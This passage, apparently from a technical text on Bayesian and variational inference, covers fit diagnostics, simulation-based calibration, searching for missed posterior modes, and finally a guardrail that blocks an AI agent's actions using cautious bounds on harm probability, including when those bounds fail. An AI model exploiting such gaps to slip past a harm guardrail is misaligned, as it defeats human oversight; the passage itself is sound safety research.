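Solutions that agree on all these queries can count as one hypothesis for that purpose, with their posterior probabilities added. This matters for any rule with a cut-off on posterior probability, because each of 3,628,800 copies may fall below the cut-off even though their total is well above it. A solution that differs on even one important query should stay separate, even if its weights or average accuracy are very similar.

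Average disagreement on a standard test set can hide important differences between networks. Two networks could agree on 9,999 of 10,000 queries and give opposite answers on the one about whether an action is safe. The measured difference also depends on which queries are used. Fort and colleagues found a larger gap between networks trained from separate starts and networks drawn from around one solution when the test images differed from the training images.

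If the list of important queries is too long to check in full, testing a random sample gives a limited guarantee. If two networks agree on 300 random queries from the list, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 1 per cent of it. But if dangerous cases make up only 0.1 per cent of the list, the sample has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them, so the analyst has to test those cases separately.

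## Checking a fit on the eight-schools model

An analyst can compare the predictions of two solutions only after finding both. Usually the analyst has only one approximate posterior, q, and has to judge it without knowing the true posterior. Statisticians often test checks for this on the eight-schools model, which has only ten unknowns but is still hard to approximate with a standard variational fit.

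### The model and its two parameterizations

Eight schools each ran a coaching programme for a test. School j reported an estimated gain y_j and a standard error σ_j. The first school, for example, reported a gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15. The model assumes that the true gains θ_j come from a common Gaussian:

y_j ~ N(θ_j, σ_j²), θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²).

The unknowns are the eight true gains, their overall mean μ and their spread τ.

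The difficulty comes from τ, because every gain has to be close to μ when τ is small. Given μ and τ, the posterior standard deviation of the first school's gain is 0.1 when τ is 0.1 and 8.3 when τ is 10. A plot of the gain against log τ is therefore funnel-shaped. A factorized Gaussian cannot match this shape because it gives the gain the same standard deviation at every value of τ.

In *Yes, but Did It Work?*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) fitted such a Gaussian with automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), a general-purpose program that minimizes reverse KL. To reach the neck of the funnel, q would have to be very narrow in all eight gains, which would lower its entropy, so the fit stayed in the wide part. It overestimated τ and, unusually for reverse KL, overstated the uncertainty about every school's gain.

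The version above is the centred parameterization. In the non-centred one, θ_j = μ + τθ*_j, where θ*_j has a standard Gaussian prior, and we fit q to the θ*_j. The model is the same, but the prior width of θ*_j, unlike that of θ_j, does not depend on τ. This removes most of the funnel when the data are weak, as they are here.

### Reading the importance weights

If q were exact, the ratio of prior times likelihood to q would be the same at every draw. If q's tails are too light, a few draws have very large ratios. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) introduced a way to stabilize these ratios, called importance weights, by fitting a curve to the largest ones. Yao and colleagues adapted the method to check variational fits.

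The analyst draws S hypotheses from q, computes their weights and keeps the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer. For 1,000 draws, that means about 95 weights. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to these weights. Its estimated shape parameter, k̂, measures how heavy the tail is. A distribution with shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k, so its variance is infinite when k exceeds 0.5. The unknown evidence Z scales every weight equally, so it does not affect k̂.

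Yao and colleagues treat a k̂ below 0.5 as good and one between 0.5 and 0.7 as imperfect but usable. Above 0.7, they advise changing the fit or switching to MCMC. On the eight-schools data, k̂ was 1.00 for the centred fit and 0.64 for the non-centred one. A comparison with the true posterior confirmed that the non-centred fit was much closer.

For a pair of unknowns with correlation c, the factorized reverse-KL fit has a theoretical k of exactly c. The variance of their sum under q is a fraction 1 − c of its posterior variance, so the average of the weight raised to the power a is finite only if a is below 1/c, which gives k = c. The earlier pair, with a correlation of 0.9, would therefore exceed the threshold of 0.7. A pair with a correlation of 0.7 would be right at the threshold, yet a nominal 95 per cent interval from its fit has only 84 per cent coverage. A k̂ just below 0.7 means that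 the weights can still correct q's averages, but the uncorrected q may be quite inaccurate. Yao and colleagues recommend applying the correction even when k̂ is low.

The check needs only one fit, and it also detects an optimizer that has stopped too early. In a regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ was 0.61 under a strict stopping rule and 4.4 under ADVI's default rule.

k̂ is much less sensitive to a q that is too wide. If the posterior is N(0, 1) and q is N(0, 100), the weights have an upper limit and k̂ raises no alarm. The effective sample size would reveal this error. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it estimates how many independent posterior draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here it is 14 per cent of the number of draws.

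Recent studies agree that k̂ is an imperfect guide to accuracy. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear relationship in penalized regression between k̂ and the prediction error of a mean-field fit relative to HMC. *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations* (2025) reports a k̂ high enough to trigger a warning on a long-tailed target and attributes it to the flow's light tails. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) points out that k̂ measures the reliability of importance sampling, so a smaller value does not necessarily mean a more accurate posterior.

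### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests the fitting procedure on many data sets simulated from known parameter values. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version. For the eight schools, the analyst draws μ and τ from the prior, then eight true gains, then eight reported gains. The analyst then fits q to the reported gains and takes L draws of τ from q. The rank is the number of these draws that are below the τ that generated the data.

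If q is the exact posterior, the generating value and the L draws all come from the same distribution given the data, so the generating value is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L. The analyst repeats the procedure for many data sets and checks whether the histogram of ranks is flat. A U shape means that q is too narrow on average, and a hump means that it is too wide. A slope indicates bias. Too many low ranks, for example, mean that q's draws tend to be too high. For the pair with a correlation of 0.9, about 29 per cent of the ranks would fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 29 per cent in the highest tenth.

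Yao and colleagues considered a flat histogram too strict a requirement for variational inference, since q may have a good centre but the wrong width. Their variational version, VSBC, tests only whether the histogram is symmetric. On the eight-schools model, it showed no bias in the first school's gain. But τ, one of the model's main quantities, was too high on average in the centred parameterization and too low in the non-centred one, even though the non-centred fit was usable according to k̂.

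MCMC needs checking too. Talts and colleagues ran simulation-based calibration on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 10,000 simulated data sets and found that the centred parameterization gave values of τ that were too large. The non-centred version showed no sign of bias, so it is a better reference.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, used SBC to correct the intervals as well as to test them. They fitted centred ADVI to 1,000 data sets simulated from the eight-schools model and found a single factor, about 2.5, by which to widen the intervals for μ. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the original 95 per cent intervals had about 57 per cent coverage. The widened intervals had 96 per cent coverage. Part of the widening compensates for fits that were centred too high or too low, so the coverage is right only on average.

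Unless q comes from an amortized network, SBC takes a lot of computation because each simulated data set needs its own fit. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) states that SBC usually uses hundreds of simulated data sets.

### Failures that average out

Errors in opposite directions can cancel when SBC averages over data sets. Yao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a leukaemia data set with 7,129 features and 72 patients. ADVI badly underestimated the size of one coefficient, but VSBC showed no bias in it. The coefficient's prior was symmetric about zero, so the errors for positive and negative values offset each other. In this case k̂ was 9.8, which clearly indicated a poor approximation.

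An error can also be too rare to affect the average. Suppose q always omits a hypothesis that has a prior probability of 1 per cent and gives a parameter a larger value than any other hypothesis does. About 10 of every 1,000 simulated data sets will come from this hypothesis, and in all of them the parameter's true value will have the highest rank. In a histogram with 20 bars, the last bar will then contain about 60 data sets instead of 50, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 data sets, it will contain about 595 instead of 500, and the excess will be easy to see.

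Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) show in *Posterior SBC* how much a failure can depend on the data. They used HMC to fit a hierarchical model like the eight-schools one, with 50 groups of five observations. SBC with 500 data sets simulated from the prior found no problem in either the centred or the non-centred parameterization. They then concentrated the test on parameter values that were plausible given a particular data set. This showed that the non-centred version was miscalibrated when the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, and that the centred version was miscalibrated when the groups were similar and the noise was large.

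Their method, posterior SBC, draws parameters from the fitted posterior, simulates new data from them, and refits the model to the old and new data together. Including the old data is essential, because without them an exact posterior can appear miscalibrated. Cai and colleagues show this with one unknown that has an N(0, 1) prior and one observation with a noise variance of 1. When the observation is 1, the exact posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Correcting it for the apparent miscalibration changes the mean to 0.75 and the standard deviation to 0.61, so the corrected posterior is biased and overconfident.

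Other recent methods look for errors that an average would hide. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) recommends checking calibration separately in different regions, so that opposite errors cannot cancel. *GenSBI* (2026), a software package, includes a test that trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of parameters and data from pairs whose parameters come from q. The analyst can examine the result at the observed data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasizes that the choice of quantity to rank also matters. For example, ranking the log-likelihood can expose the network mentioned earlier that always returns the prior, while ranking only the parameters cannot.

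### Equal weights and a missing peak

Suppose a peak holds 1 per cent of the posterior probability, and q omits it but is otherwise exact. The ratio p/q is then 0.99 at every draw from q. The analyst does not know the evidence Z, so cannot distinguish a constant weight of 0.99Z from the constant weight of Z that an exact fit would give. The effective sample size equals the number of draws, which is the best possible result. The weights have no tail, so the theoretical k is 0, although software may leave k̂ undefined when all the weights are identical. The ELBO is 0.01 nats below the log evidence, which is the gap derived earlier for a dropped hypothesis. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example in which a Gaussian fitted to one of two isolated peaks has a k of 0 even if it misses 80 per cent of the posterior.

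Posterior SBC can also miss a dropped peak. Removing one hypothesis, and with it a peak, from an exact posterior gives the exact posterior for a prior that excludes that hypothesis. If the refits omit the hypothesis too, the parameter draws, simulated data and refits are consistent with one another, so the ranks are uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues think a biased fit is very unlikely to stay consistent as data are added, but a fit that drops the same peak every time is an exception.

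In practice, q may give the peak a tiny probability instead of zero. The table shows the diagnostics when this probability is one in a million. The middle column gives the result when no draw lands on the peak, which happens in 999 of every 1,000 batches.

| | Exact value | Estimate from 1,000 draws from q | Typical estimate from 1,000 posterior draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 1% | 100% | about 1% |
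| ELBO, relative to the log evidence | −0.01 | −0.01 | – |
| Evidence upper bound, relative to the log evidence | +0.08 | – | about +0.08 |

In the one remaining batch, a single draw has a weight of 10,000, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 1.2. The effective sample size therefore responds strongly to the missing peak, but its usual estimate depends on draws that almost never occur. k̂ has the further weakness that the fit would pass even with unlimited draws, because no weight exceeds 10,000 and the theoretical k is still 0.

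When q misses a peak, k̂ can still be high if q also fits poorly around the remaining peak. In the leukaemia example, ADVI missed a peak in one of the scale parameters, and k̂ was very high. k̂ is least reliable for detecting a missing peak when q fits the rest of the posterior well.

### Checks that use other samples

A check can detect the missing peak only if it uses information from a source other than q. These sources differ in how much work they require and in how they can fail.

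| Check | Main cost | How it can miss a peak |
|---|---|---|
| SBC with draws from the prior | Hundreds or thousands of refits | Few data sets come from a rare hypothesis |
| Long or tempered Monte Carlo | Hours, where a variational fit may take minutes | No chain reaches the peak |
| Many restarts | One fit per start | No start leads to the peak |
| Evidence upper bound | Samples from the posterior | The samples do not include the peak |

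An ordinary MCMC chain moves in small steps, so a deep gap between peaks can keep it from crossing from one to another. Tempering makes the gap shallower by raising the posterior density to a power below 1. If the density in the gap is a millionth of its height at the peaks, a power of 0.25 makes it about a thirtieth. The chain can then cross, and later stages restore the original density. Tempering helps less when a peak is very narrow, because the chain still has to reach a small region in a large space.

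*High-dimensional inference for the γ-ray sky with differentiable programming* (2026) shows why an independent run is useful. The variational fit tended to concentrate on one mode and underrepresent the others, even though coverage for individual parameters was well calibrated on average. The researchers tried a more flexible flow, a more mass-covering divergence and heavier tails. They still recommend checking the final results with HMC, although they say it may also have difficulty mapping every mode.

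Restarts work best from widely scattered starting points. As with deep ensembles, a peak that few starts lead to can take hundreds of fits to find. To combine the fits, *Pathfinder* (2021) pools draws from independent variational runs and resamples them according to their importance weights. A peak found by several runs can get too much weight if each draw's weight uses only the q of its own run. Suppose nine runs find a peak with 99 per cent of the posterior probability and one finds a peak with the other 1 per cent. The small peak then ends up with 0.1 per cent. Dividing the posterior density by the average density of all ten fits gives the correct 1 per cent.

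The evidence upper bound (EUBO) replaces the ELBO's average over q with an average over the posterior:

EUBO = E_p[log p̃(h) − log q(h)] = log Z + KL(p||q).

Blessing, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond ELBOs*, compared measures of this kind on 12 types of target distribution. They concluded that the ELBO and the ordinary effective sample size are insensitive to mode collapse, while the EUBO and an effective sample size computed from target samples can detect it. Only 5 of the 12 types came with target samples, and those without included the credit, cancer and sonar problems, which are closer to what an analyst would face in practice.

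The reference samples also have to include the missing peak, which they won't if they come from an MCMC run that never reached it. Simulated data avoid this problem because the parameters that generated each data set are an exact draw from that data set's posterior. Averaging log p̃ − log q at those parameters over many simulated data sets estimates the average EUBO across data sets, but not the EUBO for the observed data set.

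### Error bounds and conformal regions

The checks so far give warnings, but neither they nor a small KL divergence can limit how wrong a reported mean or standard deviation is. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which q is a standard Gaussian and the posterior has much heavier tails. The reverse KL stays below 0.12 nats, while the posterior variance can be arbitrarily larger than q's.

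The solution from Huggins and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the version based on squared distances is at most ε, then the mean and every standard deviation are wrong by at most ε. This distance usually can't be computed directly, so they bound it using the ELBO, the moments of q and an upper bound on the log evidence called the CUBO. The CUBO depends on the average squared importance weight under q, so it needs no posterior samples.

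The guarantee applies to the exact CUBO, but an analyst has only an estimate. The exact CUBO is 2.3 nats above the log evidence for the q that gives the 1 per cent peak a probability of one in a million. But a typical estimate from 1,000 draws is 0.01 nats below the log evidence, as is the ELBO. The two bounds then appear to coincide, and a fit that has lost a peak passes the check.

Conformal prediction corrects interval coverage without assuming that q is accurate. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2024) apply it to amortized posteriors in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*. They simulate new pairs of parameters and data and give each pair the score 1/q, which is high when the true parameters have low density under q. With 999 pairs and a target of 95 per cent, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. The region for a new data set contains every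 parameter value whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the new data come from the same prior and simulator, the region contains the true parameters with probability at least 95 per cent, and at most 95.1 per cent if the scores have a continuous distribution.

This guarantee holds for any q, however poor, but only on average over data sets. Suppose q gives zero density to a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 per cent. Pairs from that hypothesis have infinite scores, but they are too rare in the calibration set to make the cut-off infinite. The 95 per cent region then contains the truth about 96 per cent of the time when another hypothesis is true and never when this one is. If the analyst asked for more than 99 per cent coverage, the cut-off would usually be infinite and the region would include every possible parameter value.

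## Searching for missed peaks in a mixture target

When a check suggests that q has missed a peak, the analyst still has to find it. Researchers compare search methods on artificial targets whose peaks they know. A common target is an equally weighted mixture of 40 round Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre placed at random between −40 and 40 in every coordinate.

The difficulty of finding a missed peak depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a peak's nearest neighbour is typically about 6 standard deviations away, as in the earlier example with peaks at ±3. In 50 dimensions, two centres are typically about 230 standard deviations apart.

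The target integrates to 1, so its log evidence is zero. If q fits m of the 40 peaks perfectly and omits the rest, its ELBO is log(m/40). That is −3.69 for one peak and −0.03 for 39.

### Mixture families

An obvious remedy is to let q be a mixture too, with components q_k and weights w_k. Write L_k for the ELBO that component k would have by itself. The ELBO of the mixture is then

ELBO(q) = Σ w_k L_k + Σ w_k KL(q_k||q).

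The second sum rewards components for differing from one another. With K components, its maximum is log K, which it reaches when the components have equal weights and do not overlap.

This reward is too small to move a component across a gap. Suppose two components sit on the same peak of the 40-peak target. Separating them completely gains at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. But if one moves to a point 10 standard deviations from the nearest centre, its L_k falls by 50 nats. The optimizer therefore tends to leave both on the same peak. This is the collapse that Soletskyi and colleagues analysed for two peaks.

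Using more components finds more peaks, but with diminishing returns. If each component settles on one of the 40 peaks at random, 10 components reach about 9 different peaks, 40 reach about 25 and 100 reach about 37. A 95 per cent chance of reaching all 40 requires about 260 components, or more if some peaks attract few starting points.

A mixture can also find every peak but weight the peaks wrongly. When the components do not overlap, the best w_k is proportional to exp(L_k), so a component that fits its peak badly loses weight. For example, two peaks might have equal mass, one with two independent unknowns and the other with two unknowns correlated at 0.9. A factorized component on the correlated peak has a reverse KL of 0.83 nats, so it gets 30 per cent of the weight instead of 50. With ten such correlated pairs, it would get 0.02 per cent.

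### Variational boosting

Boosting starts with one component and adds others in turn. Each update has the form

q_new = (1 − γ) q_old + γ s,

where s is the new component and γ is its weight. As γ rises from zero, reverse KL initially changes at the rate

E_s[log(q_old/p)] − KL(q_old||p).

Only the first term depends on s, so the obvious choice is the s with the highest average of log(p/q_old). This favours regions where the current fit puts too little probability. The unknown Z only shifts this average by a constant.

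The trouble is that the criterion has no reason to give s any width. The best s puts all its mass at the point where p/q_old is highest, and there may be no such point. For the posterior with peaks at ±3 and q_old = N(3, 1), the ratio is

p(z)/q_old(z) = ½(1 + e^(−6z)),

which grows without limit as z falls. Its logarithm is 17 at the missing peak, z = −3, but 59 at z = −10, where the posterior has almost no mass. Adding a reward for the entropy of s stops it from shrinking to a point. It does not stop the drift, because a Gaussian's entropy is the same wherever its centre lies.

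One solution is to minimize the actual reverse KL over s and γ together, which here is lowest at about s = N(−3, 1) and γ = ½. Another is to replace KL with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of densities. The criterion then measures how much √s overlaps with the part of √p that √q_old does not explain. This overlap is greatest when s is almost exactly N(−3, 1). A spike at −3 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has only 14 per cent of that overlap, so maximizing the criterion no longer collapses s to a spike.

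Boosting with KL has a convergence guarantee, but it needs strong assumptions. Reverse KL is convex in q, so a standard result for the Frank–Wolfe algorithm applies. If step t uses γ = 2/(t + 2) and finds the best s by the first criterion, the divergence after t steps exceeds that of the best possible mixture by at most 2C/(t + 2), where C measures how sharply the divergence can curve between q_old and s. The guarantee therefore requires a component family for which C is finite and a best s exists, for instance one with fixed widths and centres confined to a bounded region.

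Even then, C can be enormous when q has missed a peak. In the example it is at least e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, so the bound is useless for any practical number of steps. Yet a single update with s = N(−3, 1) and γ = ½ gives the exact posterior. Finding that s is the hard part, and the guarantee assumes the search succeeds.

### Annealing

Annealing makes this search easier by flattening the target. Like the tempering described earlier, it raises the density to a power β below 1, then returns β to 1 in stages. But flattening also changes how much probability each peak holds.

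Suppose two well-separated, round Gaussian peaks have equal mass and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. In d dimensions, raising a Gaussian density to the power β multiplies its mass by a factor proportional to its standard deviation to the power d(1 − β). In the flattened target, the wide peak therefore has 2^(d(1−β)) times the mass of the narrow one.

| Power β | Narrow peak's share, 1 dimension | 10 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
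|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 3% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

If samples could keep moving freely between the peaks, each peak's share would return to 50 per cent as β rose to 1. But the gap between the peaks deepens as β rises, and samples stop crossing it. If they stop at β = 0.1 in ten dimensions, about 2 of every 1,000 samples will remain stuck on the narrow peak. Annealing then finds that peak but understates its probability by a factor of about 250.

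Importance weights can correct for having too few samples on the narrow peak. Annealed importance sampling would give a sample there about 512 times the weight of one on the wide peak. But the correction is noisy, because the narrow peak's estimated share of the probability is 51 per cent with two samples there and 34 per cent with one. There is also a 14 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 samples is on the narrow peak, and reweighting cannot recover the peak in that case.

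If an annealed mixture fit still has a component on each peak when β reaches 1, and each component fits its peak well, setting w_k proportional to exp(L_k) restores the correct weights.

### Importance-weighted bounds

Another way to broaden q is to change the objective. The importance-weighted ELBO averages K importance weights before taking the logarithm:

ELBO_K(q) = E[log((1/K) Σ p̃(z_k)/q(z_k))],

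where z_1 to z_K are independent draws from q. With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. It never falls as K increases, and it approaches log Z. A draw in a region of low posterior density now costs little if another draw in the same group has a high weight.

The table gives the shortfall from log Z for two fits to the posterior with peaks at ±3.

| Draws K | One peak, N(3, 1) | Both peaks, N(0, 10) |
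|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | about 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The ordinary ELBO is higher for the Gaussian fitted to one peak, but using two draws in the objective makes it higher for the wide Gaussian. The wide Gaussian still puts too much mass between the peaks, so it is useful as a source of draws for reweighting, with an effective sample size of 54 per cent of the number of draws. An analyst who uses this objective should therefore report weighted averages over the draws instead of reading probabilities from q.

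Jiang, Matsubara and Tran (2026) explain in *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* that increasing K also lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of the usual gradient estimate, in proportion to 1/√K. Raising K from 1 to 100 draws cuts the ratio to about a tenth. Offsetting that by averaging would take about 100 groups of 100 draws for every original draw.

Jiang and colleagues change the direction of each step so that it follows the Wasserstein geometry of Gaussian distributions. They prove that this stops the signal-to-noise ratio from shrinking towards zero as K grows. They also report that their fits cover the posterior's tails better than those of established methods. But q is still a single Gaussian, so the method can widen it but can't give it separate peaks.

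An objective that favors the wide fit also helps only if the optimizer can find that fit. If q has settled on one of two peaks at ±10, the gradient gives no information about the other peak for any feasible K. Reweighted wake-sleep, which updates q by using weighted draws to reduce the forward KL, failed earlier for the same reason.

### Forty peaks in 50 dimensions

Blessing and colleagues ran many of these remedies on the 40-peak target in 2, 50 and 200 dimensions. To measure how many peaks a sampler reached, they assigned each sample to the component with the highest density at that point. Their score, entropic mode coverage, is the entropy of the peaks' shares of the samples, divided by log 40. It is 0 if all samples belong to the same peak and 1 if all peaks have equal shares.

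In two dimensions, every method except the single factorized Gaussian reached all the peaks. In 50 dimensions, the case shown in the table, only the diffusion-based samplers avoided collapse by this measure. The numbers of peaks for the first two methods are inferred from their ELBOs, assuming a perfect fit to the peaks they found. The other coverage figures come from separate runs with slightly different settings.

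| Method | ELBO | Peaks reached | Target evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized Gaussian | −3.69 | 1 of 40 | 2 million |
| Gaussian mixture | −1.72 | about 7 of 40 | 0.6 million |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | −877 | coverage 0 | 3 million |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | −13 | coverage 0.99 | 480 million |
| Monte Carlo diffusion | −185 | coverage 0.99 | 1,300 million |

The Gaussian mixture started with ten components and could add or remove them during training. It found seven peaks, close to the nine that ten components would reach if they landed at random. It needed about 800 times fewer evaluations than the denoising diffusion sampler.

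The factorized Gaussian has a higher ELBO than both diffusion samplers, although it missed 39 peaks. Part of the difference in ELBO is an artefact, because a diffusion sampler's ELBO covers the whole path from noise to sample, which makes it a looser bound. The factorized Gaussian's effective sample size was 99.7 per cent, so that measure did not show the missed peaks either.

A flow trained with annealed importance sampling also collapsed in 50 dimensions, although its objective, an alpha-divergence with α = 2, penalizes missing mass even more heavily than forward KL. This mass-covering objective did not prevent collapse when the samples did not reach all the modes.

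Even a coverage score of 0.99 does not show that a method found every peak, because a sampler that spreads its samples evenly over 39 of 40 peaks scores 0.993. Coverage can also be high when the samples are not on the peaks. When Blessing and colleagues switched off both the moves and the resampling in sequential Monte Carlo, the samples remained draws from the initial Gaussian. Coverage was 0.987, but the ELBO was −32,034.

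With resampling, coverage in 50 dimensions fell to zero, probably because a few samples have far higher weights than the rest, so resampling fills the population with copies of them. Blessing and colleagues conclude that removing the resampling step prevents mode collapse. However, the unmoved samples score as well on coverage as the version with moves but no resampling, so coverage alone cannot show whether that version found the peaks or merely stayed spread out.

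The ranking also changes with the target. On a distribution over 14 × 14 images of digits (196 dimensions, ten classes), the flow had a coverage of 0.92 and the Gaussian mixture only 0.16. On 28 × 28 images of clothing, the best methods scored about 0.62, the same as a sampler that draws equally from about four of the ten classes. Blessing and colleagues found that, on the clothing images, every method either lost modes or produced poor samples.

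### Importance-weighted score matching

Wang and colleagues (2025) use importance-weighted score matching to train a diffusion sampler on an objective based on forward KL. The network learns the score, the gradient of the log density, at each noise level. The algorithm keeps a buffer of the sampler's past outputs, adds noise to them, and weights each noisy point by an estimate of how under-represented it is in the buffer, so that errors in neglected regions count more.

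They tested it on mixtures of 40, 80 and 120 Gaussians in two dimensions. The table compares it with the strongest competitor overall, iterated denoising energy matching (iDEM), which is a similar sampler without the weights. Lower values are better on both measures. The total variation here compares histograms of the samples.

| Peaks | Wasserstein distance, weighted | Wasserstein distance, iDEM | Total variation, weighted | Total variation, iDEM |
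|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 80 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 120 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The Wasserstein distances rise partly because the square that contains the centres is three times as wide for 120 peaks as for 40. Relative to the square's width, the weighted method's error rises by less than a fifth.

Wang and colleagues do not count the peaks that each method found. If the peaks are separate, a total variation of 0.19 makes it unlikely that the sampler missed more than about 7 of the 40, but it could have missed a few. Some of the peaks may not be separate, however. The printed formula gives each of m components a variance of m and spreads the centres over a square of side 2m, so the average spacing is only two standard deviations. Two equal Gaussians that close together merge into a single peak. If the experiments used this formula, the 120-component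 target has far fewer than 120 peaks.

In a separate comparison on the 40-peak target, the weights increased training time from 1.0 to 1.7 hours and roughly halved the Wasserstein distance. The trained network produced 10,000 samples in 1.5 seconds.

An alternative method needs no training and instead estimates the score at every step by evaluating the target at random nearby points. With 1,000 points per estimate, it took 208 seconds to draw 10,000 samples and had a slightly lower Wasserstein distance on the 40-peak target, but a worse total variation. At those speeds, training the network saves time only beyond about 300,000 samples. On the 120-peak target, the untrained method was much less accurate, with a Wasserstein distance of 11.2.

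The results were weaker in high dimensions. For a cluster of 13 particles (39 coordinates), the total variation distance between the energies of the samples and those of a long MCMC run was 0.15. For 55 particles (165 coordinates), it was 0.98, so the two sets of energies hardly overlapped. iDEM did marginally worse, at 0.99.

### Knowing where to look

These experiments also gave the samplers information that an analyst may not have. Wang and colleagues confined the samples to a box with sides 25 per cent longer than the square containing the centres. Blessing and colleagues used the known extent of the target to set the width of the starting distribution, and showed in a separate experiment how much this width affects the results. The table gives their results for sequential Monte Carlo on the two-dimensional target.

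| Standard deviation of the starting Gaussian | Coverage | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | −3.72 |
| 10 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| 30 | 0.96 | −0.67 |

The sampler found essentially one peak when it began from the narrowest starting distribution. An analyst who chose the width by the ELBO would probably pick 10, although a width of 30 gave much better coverage. Blessing and colleagues also found that learning the starting distribution often caused mode collapse while raising the ELBO.

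Knowing which region contains the peaks is not enough to find them all in high dimensions. Suppose every peak is at least 6 units wide in each direction and lies in a box 100 units wide. In two dimensions, each peak fills at least 0.36 per cent of the box, so a few hundred well-placed evaluations can find them all. In ten dimensions, a peak can fill as little as 6 × 10⁻¹³ of the box, and a complete search could take more than a trillion evaluations.

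No number of evaluations can rule out a missed peak unless peaks have a known minimum width. Suppose a method has evaluated prior times likelihood, and its gradient, at a billion points and found no sign of another peak. A second posterior could match all those values and gradients and still have an extra peak between the points, narrow enough to avoid them all and tall enough to hold 1 per cent of the probability, or 50 per cent. The method would return the same q for both posteriors, so its output cannot show that no peak is missing. Excluding the second posterior requires knowledge about the model itself, such as a proof that the log density is concave or a complete list of the hypotheses.

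## Harm bounds in a bandit that can explode

An analyst with a complete list of hypotheses can compute the posterior by adding up every term, without missing any peaks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) test a guardrail for AI systems on such a problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They call each hypothesis a theory. Each theory gives a probability for the data seen so far and a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail blocks an action if the risk is too high. Since nobody knows which theory is true, they bound the true probability of harm by the probability of harm under a cautious but still plausible theory.

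If one of the theories is correct, a majority vote among them could still overrule it, but the highest risk estimate can't be lower than the correct one. In practice some theories fit the data much better than others, so the guardrail also needs a rule for how implausible a theory must be before it can be ignored.

### The cautious theory

Suppose four theories each have a prior probability of 0.25, and the data have led to the posterior probabilities below. The third column gives the probability that a certain action causes harm if the theory is true.

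| Theory | Posterior | Harm | Posterior × harm | Posterior as a share of the total down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

The posterior predictive probability of harm is the sum of the fourth column, 0.055. If D is true, this is far too low.

The bound in Proposition 3.3 is the harm probability under the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Here that theory is D, so the bound is 0.9. The proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that no two theories are the same distribution, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Under these conditions the posterior converges to the true theory, which eventually has the highest posterior probability. The bound holds from then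 on because the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, while its posterior is no larger. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as large as the true theory's.

The proposition gives no estimate of how many observations this takes, and until then the bound can fail. If D's posterior were 0.01 instead of 0.02, its product would be 0.009, the guardrail would choose C, and the bound would be 0.2 even if D were true. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the KL divergence from the true theory to the rival, so it can take a very large number of observations to distinguish two theories that predict nearly the same data.

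### The plausible set

An agent's observations depend on its own earlier actions, so they are rarely independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive a second group of results without that assumption.

Proposition 4.2 limits how far misleading evidence can lower the posterior probability of the true theory. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, this posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior probability. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this reciprocal never rises from one observation to the next. So for δ = 1/20, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

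The limit cannot be improved in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and gives a particular outcome of the first observation a probability of 5 per cent, while its only rival predicts that outcome with certainty. The outcome occurs in 5 per cent of cases, and the true theory's posterior then falls to about 0.05 per cent. Later data cannot raise it, because the two theories agree about everything after the first observation.

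Proposition 4.3 uses this to bound the true probability of harm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.018/(0.05 × 0.25) = 1.44, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Proposition 4.5 is more useful. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps theory n in the plausible set if

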